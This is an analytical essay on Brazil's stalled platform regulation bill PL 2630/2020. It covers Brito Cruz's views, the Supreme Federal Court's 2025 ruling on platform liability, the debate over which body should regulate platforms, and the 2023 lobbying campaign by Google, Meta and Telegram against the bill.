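Anti-corruption law imposes an obligation of means. A company must run a serious compliance programme, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no employee will pay a bribe. Consumer law often adds an obligation of result. If weak security at a bank lets criminals steal a customer's money through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, the bank has failed to provide a secure service and must also compensate the customer, whether or not it was at fault.

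Costa and colleagues want platform regulation to rest mainly on obligations of means, with specific rules set in advance and a specialised, independent regulator to supervise them. They regard lawsuits over individual harm as a complement. By this standard, PL 2630/2020 was a hybrid. Articles 7 and 11 created administrative duties, while Article 6 added exceptions to the Marco Civil's liability rule. They say Congress's reluctance to name a regulator made this ambiguity worse.

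The paper states that its authors contributed equally, so these are shared positions rather than Brito Cruz's alone. They are consistent with what he said in 2023 but more open to civil liability.

### What the Supreme Court changed

In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court declared Article 19 partly unconstitutional. The majority found that requiring a court order no longer protected fundamental rights in every situation. Costa and colleagues set out the new rules as follows:

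| Content or service | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Most crimes and unlawful acts, and accounts reported as inauthentic | If it fails to act after a notice, with no court order needed |
| Crimes against honour, such as defamation | Only if it disobeys a court order |
| Email, closed video or voice meetings, and private messages | Only if it disobeys a court order |
| Paid adverts, boosted posts and artificial distribution networks, such as bots | Presumed liable without notice, unless it shows that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
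| Mass circulation of listed serious crimes | If it failed systemically to take adequate steps to prevent or remove the content |

Separate rules apply to election content. The court also required annual transparency reports, complaint channels, a right to appeal moderation decisions and a legal representative in Brazil. Itabira Online, a regional news site, reports that the court gave the big companies 60 days to introduce measures to protect users.

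Much of this resembles the stalled bill. Six of the seven categories on the court's list of serious crimes broadly match Article 11. The court left out breaches of health rules and added human trafficking. It was more lenient on paid promotion than Silva's Article 6, which gave platforms no express defence of having acted diligently. The court also ruled out strict liability, which had been one of Barata's main complaints.

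The notice rule is a setback for the position Brito Cruz took in 2023. If someone now reports the post about abolishing the armed forces as a crime, the platform must decide whether the report is right, and it risks damages only if it wrongly leaves the post up. The person who posted it can appeal, but the platform decides the appeal too. The important exception is defamation, where he already thought the courts protected reputation too much. A politician who complains of an insult must still persuade a judge before the platform becomes liable.

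Even so, Costa and colleagues call the decision a significant advance, because it recognised a duty of care and tied it to systemic failure. *Platform Duty of Care after the Supreme Court Ruling* (Hartmann, Costa and colleagues, 2025), an article in the law journal *Sequência* that Brito Cruz co-signed, is more critical. It argues that the court blurred the two kinds of duty by telling platforms to take preventive steps, as a regulator would, but making failure a matter for civil liability. The court also left open whether a systemic failure depends on the scale of the harm, on repeated omissions or on inadequate systems.

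The four authors conclude that courts can't settle this alone. They think judges lack the mandate and the capacity to design a system of monitoring and sanctions, and that deciding case by case will produce inconsistent rulings. They therefore want Congress to define the duty and have an agency supervise it. Cortez and Pilati (2026) independently reach a similar view in *O entendimento do STF sobre os Temas 533 e 987*, arguing that the ruling shows the need for specific legislation and does not replace the legislature.

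Neither the August brief nor the article discusses the danger of excessive removal, which had worried Brito Cruz in 2023, in connection with the ruling. The article dates the ruling to November 2025, probably because the court published the full judgment that month. The article is his latest known text on the subject, and no statement by him from 2026 is known.

### Who should be the regulator?

The justices could not agree on who should supervise the new duties. Moraes proposed Anatel, the telecoms agency, and Gilmar Mendes proposed the ANPD, the data protection authority. Others suggested the National Council of Justice, the Prosecutor-General's office, a body drawn from several sectors, or self-regulation.

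Anatel has the advantage of being an established agency, and it has already tried to regulate platforms. In 2024 it ordered online marketplaces to check adverts for uncertified mobile phones and television receivers, and the companies challenged the order in court. But whether a phone is certified has a clear factual answer, unlike most questions about speech. Participants in the 2024 workshop noted that Anatel had no expertise in content moderation.

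The ANPD's experience is closer to systemic oversight. In its 2024 case against TikTok, it demanded a plan for better age checks and for deleting children's accounts, which meant changing how the service worked instead of ruling on individual videos. Workshop participants described the ANPD as an institution still being built. Its position has improved since then, because in September 2025 the government gave it the job of enforcing the Digital ECA, a new law protecting children online. But protecting children's data is very different from deciding how platforms should treat political speech.

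A new body could have the right expertise and safeguards from the start. Coalizão de checadores (2023), a statement by Brazilian fact-checking organisations, called for one with its own budget and independence from existing government departments. It also called for guaranteed seats for certified fact-checkers, who would then have influence over rules that could increase demand for their work. Some workshop participants doubted that Congress would approve any new regulator.

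Congress can't easily create a regulator by itself either, because, as Costa and colleagues point out, only the executive can propose creating or designating one. That makes their complaint about Congress's hesitation in 2023 a little unfair. They ask the government to send Congress a bill creating or designating a regulator, and ask Congress to define its structure, powers and independence.

Brito Cruz and his co-authors don't choose between the candidate agencies. The ANPD looks like a better starting point than Anatel on the evidence from 2024, but the choice of agency matters less than who appoints its directors, whether a president can dismiss them and who controls its budget. Brito Cruz and his co-authors have not yet answered those questions in detail. The August brief explains why they matter. In 2020 the Senate left out content duties that a public body could enforce, partly because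 civil society groups feared giving such powers to Bolsonaro's government. The brief cites an InternetLab paper that Brito Cruz co-wrote as evidence of pressure from these groups.

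## How did he see the 2023 push, the companies' lobbying and the bill's failure?

In March 2023, Brito Cruz hoped Congress would pass a platform law that year, but he was uneasy about the government's approach. Two months after the riot of 8 January, the government had still not published a proposal. In his interview with Agência Pública that month, he said the urgency was limiting consultation.

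In its annual report for 2023, InternetLab (2025) similarly wrote that the attack put content moderation at the centre of public debate and that the bill gained traction in a polarised climate. This is the institution's view and not necessarily Brito Cruz's.

Brito Cruz was matter-of-fact about the companies' motives, saying that regulation would cost them money and could affect their business models. He thought opponents of the bill should say what rules they would favour instead. He also thought smaller platforms might struggle more with regulation than the giants. The April text partly addressed this concern by covering only services with more than 10 million monthly users in Brazil, though a service just over that threshold could still have far fewer staff than Google.

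The industry expressed its most specific preferences in private. The fullest account of its lobbying is Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil’s “Fake News Bill”* (2025), an investigation based on visitor records, internal company messages and interviews with lobbyists, many of them unnamed. The reporters examined the metadata of amendments that deputies filed on 6 April 2022, the day of the first urgency vote, and found that Rebeca Mota had written at least 12 of them. She worked for the Digital Citizenship Institute, which technology trade associations fund. Her drafts would have delayed the law's start, removed joint liability for advertising providers and cut transparency duties to protect trade secrets.

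In public, the companies mostly asked for more time. Before the 2023 vote, Google paid to promote an article by Marcelo Lacerda, its head of government relations, arguing that the text needed more discussion, according to Congresso em Foco's *Google pressiona por adiamento de votação do PL das Fake News*. Think Tank ABES (2023), which belongs to the software industry's association, also asked for more debate, even if the Chamber voted to fast-track the bill. Brito Cruz had a similar complaint about consultation, but he wanted a law within the year. A company that would prefer no law benefits from delay even if nobody uses the time to improve the text.

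### The lobbying before the urgency vote

Agência Pública counted 203 logged visits to the Chamber between February and June 2023 by lobbyists for companies such as Meta, Google, TikTok, Microsoft and Amazon, and for their trade associations, law firms and consultants. The real number was probably higher, because Brazil has no lobbying law and company insiders said some visits are never logged. But the log doesn't reliably show what each meeting was about, so some may have concerned other bills.

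Deputy Maurício Marcon recalled one of these meetings two years later. He said a woman, whom his office identified as Mota, had told him that no artificial intelligence could make the decisions the bill required, so people would have to make them. If he got married today, she said, the platform would not approve his story for six months. Silva's April text did not require platforms to approve posts before publication.

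Meta focused on the evangelical caucus, one of the largest blocs in Congress. In the week of 20 April, its lobbyists met the deputies Sóstenes Cavalcante and Pastor Eurico. Cavalcante received a paper document warning that platforms might have to ban Bible passages. It cited Leviticus 20:13, which prescribes death for sex between men, and 1 Timothy 2:12, which tells women to be silent. Eli Borges, who then led the caucus, told Agência Pública that he mobilised religious leaders across the country, and that they called deputies who would need their support at the next election.

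Sources disagree about who wrote the document. Agência Pública attributes it to Meta and says three people inside the company confirmed that Meta's lobbyists had led the effort to win over the caucus. *Brazil*, an account by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, describes the document as anonymous and says a trade group called Câmara-e.net reportedly claimed it.

Borges warned that platforms facing fines in the millions would delete scripture to be safe. Brito Cruz had used the same reasoning against liability for individual posts. That reasoning was weaker against the April text, because a platform could have owed damages for leaving a single verse online only in a few situations. The campaign presented a reasonable concern about incentives as a likely ban on the Bible.

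### From 25 April to 9 May

On the morning of 25 April, YouTube told its creators that the bill could force it to remove large amounts of legitimate content, and asked them to speak up under a hashtag calling for more debate. That day the Chamber approved urgency by 238 votes to 192. According to Correio Braziliense's *Urgência no ataque à mentira* (2023), the request passed mainly because Arthur Lira, the Chamber's president, used his powers under its rules to overcome the opposition's pressure. A vote on the bill was planned for the next day, but the leaders allowed another week for negotiation.

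Google used that week to advertise. Agência Pública put its spending between 27 April and 2 May at more than US$350,000:

- about $112,000 to Meta, for adverts on its services
- about $111,000 to the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*, for a full page urging readers to contact their deputies
- $72,000 to the newspaper *Correio Braziliense*
- almost $35,000 to Spotify, which stopped the campaign because it bans political adverts

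Fonseca (2023) reported that the payments to Meta made Google the largest political advertiser on Facebook and Instagram in Brazil at the start of May.

The total leaves out what was probably Google's most valuable advertisement. On 1 May, a public holiday, Google placed two sentences on its search page, linked to its posts against the bill. In them it warned that the bill could increase confusion about what is true or false and could make people's experience of the internet worse. Google handles about 85% of Brazilian searches, so millions of people saw them. Even executives at other technology companies told Agência Pública that the wording was exaggerated.

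Meanwhile, Boletim da Liberdade, a free-market news site that opposed the bill, ran a "Censorship Scoreboard" that listed each deputy's position and encouraged readers to pressure those who supported it.

| Date | For the bill | Against | Undecided or not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | 236 | 193 | 84 |
| 29 April | 223 | 228 | 62 |

The first row is almost identical to the previous day's urgency vote, so the site had probably started from that roll call. Because a deputy can vote to speed up a bill and still dislike it, the table may overstate how far support fell over the three days. In net terms, opponents gained 35 deputies and supporters lost only 13. The site's co-owner, Sara Ganime, said deputies who wanted to change their entry first had to announce their position on social media. The scoreboard is therefore better evidence of what deputies were willing to say in public than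 of how they would have voted.

On 2 May, Silva asked for the postponement, officially to study late suggestions. Agência Pública reports that people in the Chamber widely saw this as an excuse, because he didn't have the votes. A lobbyist for the media companies, which supported the bill, said it was already dead by then. Silva still kept negotiating, and discussed dropping the payments to journalists and artists.

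Telegram joined in a week later, on 9 May, with a message telling its Brazilian users that the bill would end freedom of expression and let the government censor without a court's prior approval. The Brazilian Report's *Telegram moves against Fake News Bill* corrected the claim, noting that the bill gave no body the power to censor. Telegram had some basis for concern, since an authority that the bill didn't name could have started an emergency protocol without asking a judge. But that protocol would have increased a platform's liability, not let officials delete posts. The message came too late to have caused the postponement.

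### The companies' replies and the official inquiries

Google told Agência Pública that it regularly talks to legislators about how policies affect its users, and that it reports these contacts transparently and as local law requires. The Digital Citizenship Institute, now called the Digital Council, replied that every company and organisation has the right to take part in the legislative process, and that elected lawmakers decide what to make of their arguments. Telegram did not respond. Its message had named Google and Meta, but both companies denied taking part in or endorsing it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Google e Meta negam participação em manifesto do Telegram*.

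The most serious accusation was that Google had biased its search results against the bill. Netlab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that typing "PL" produced the suggestion "PL da Censura" ("Censorship Bill"). A search for information about the bill returned a sponsored link to Google's own post as the first result. Google denied changing its systems to favour content against the bill. Its lawyers told Cade, the competition authority, that isolated examples without a documented sample could not support any serious conclusion.

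It is easier to establish that Google ran the advert than that it manipulated its search system. A company can buy the top position for a search term without changing how ordinary results are ranked, and search suggestions may reflect a phrase that the bill's opponents had made popular. But Google was selling the space and using it to influence a law about itself, which is a reasonable ground for an inquiry even if the ordinary results were unchanged.

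Several authorities acted:

- **The National Consumer Secretariat** opened proceedings over suspected covert political advertising and ordered Google to correct it. According to Cleber Toledo's *Secretaria Nacional do Consumidor exige que Google também divulgue argumentos a favor*, Google also had to publish arguments for the bill. Agência Pública put the threatened fine at US$175,000 an hour.
- **Federal prosecutors in São Paulo** gave Telegram 10 days to explain its message, as Brasil de Fato reported.
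- **Justice Alexandre de Moraes** of the Supreme Federal Court ordered Telegram to delete the message and publish one that he had dictated. Telegram complied, according to The Brazilian Report (2023).
- **Arthur Lira** filed a criminal complaint against representatives of Google and Telegram, accusing them of using disinformation and their dominant position to intimidate deputies.

Agência Pública wrote in 2025 that the investigations had stalled, and reported no fine or conviction. Some of the orders may also have helped the bill's opponents. When a justice writes a company's statement for it, warnings about censorship become more persuasive, especially if the same justice has proposed amendments to the bill. The authorities could have required Google to label its message as advertising, which would have fitted Brito Cruz's long-standing preference for rules that don't depend on a message's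 content. No comment by him on these orders is known.

### What he said afterwards

There is also no known statement by Brito Cruz from the weeks between the urgency vote and Telegram's message, or about Lira's decision in April 2024 to hand the bill to a new working group. He is not known to have explained in his own name why the bill stalled.

The closest he comes to addressing this is a sentence in a January 2025 brief he wrote with Beatriz Kira and Ivar Hartmann. They write that the bill gained momentum for a vote in April 2023, but that resistance from "opposition sectors", at a time of heightened polarisation in Congress, prevented the vote. They don't mention the companies in that explanation. They also describe the bill as in political deadlock, though they expected the debate to revive after changes in the leadership of Congress and in platforms' moderation policies, and with the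 Supreme Court's ruling approaching.

The brief's remark about free speech rhetoric summarises the views of participants in the November 2024 workshop, who agreed that some people were using "freedom of expression" to mobilise the public against any discussion of regulation in Congress. Some participants also feared excessive removal of content, as Brito Cruz had in 2023, so the remark should not be read as dismissing every free speech objection as a tactic.

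The three authors were right that the debate would revive. In August 2025, Costa and colleagues wrote that American tariffs and a YouTuber's exposure of networks that sexually exploited children on the platforms had made legislation more urgent. The tariffs were supposedly prompted by President Trump's complaints that Brazil was censoring social media accounts. By then the government had drafted a new proposal.

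### Why did the bill stall?

Silva has no doubt that the strategy against the bill came from the companies. Many of the lobbyists agree, and Agência Pública found them competing for credit for killing it. But both sides have reasons to exaggerate the companies' role, since Silva failed to gather enough votes for the bill and lobbyists can earn large bonuses for blocking legislation. The timing also makes Google's change to its home page, the most famous part of the campaign, a less likely cause of the bill's failure, because opponents had overtaken supporters in the tally two days earlier. Meta's work with the evangelical deputies fits the timing better. FGV ECMI's *Big Tech positioning boosts favorable participation to the Fake News Bill*, an analysis of the debate on social media, found that the Google episode mobilised the bill's supporters, although the right still attracted far more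 engagement.

The lobbying succeeded because many deputies already opposed the bill. In the Chamber, 192 of them voted against urgency before Google bought its newspaper pages. A year earlier, Poynter (2022) had called Bolsonaro, Google and Facebook "accidental allies" against the bill. Cavalcante said his party used to see the companies as enemies that favoured the left, and that the relationship improved because of PL 2630/2020. The companies supplied arguments and organisation while the right supplied most of the votes, so it is hard to separate lobbying from the right's opposition as explanations for the bill's failure.

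Payment for journalism made the conflict worse. One lobbyist said it was a matter of life or death for Google, and support from Globo, Brazil's largest media group, let opponents present the bill as a favour to broadcasters. But the payment dispute can't fully explain the bill's failure. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Diary*, the bill had grown so large that its backers decided to split it in two, and the main part still didn't reach a vote.

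The text's flaws mattered too, though nobody has shown how many votes the bill lost because of them. It named no regulator and gave emergency powers to an unidentified authority, which made the charge of censorship easier to believe. When Lira abandoned the text in 2024, he said the censorship narrative had "contaminated" it, according to Latinoamérica21's *Regulation of Digital Platforms in Brazil on the Verge of Succumbing*. The membership of his new working group made a revival unlikely. The list published by the Câmara dos Deputados includes Borges, who had mobilised the churches, and Marcon, but also Silva.

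Lira regretted giving the companies eight days to campaign, while Brito Cruz had warned in March that the process was too hurried for proper consultation. Both could be right, because if the government had published its proposal in February and negotiated it openly, Silva might have had a settled text and could have risked an immediate vote. Instead, he was still dealing with new suggestions on the day set for the vote, after his opponents had spent a week organising. But more consultation would not have changed the minds of deputies who opposed any regulation.

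Brito Cruz's statements best support the political explanation, because he co-signed a text that attributes the bill's failure to the opposition in a polarised Congress. In his March interview, he identified the commercial interests that led companies to resist, and his comments are consistent with the rushed timetable having contributed to the failure. But he gave the interview before the campaign began, so it isn't evidence that he blamed the companies for the outcome.
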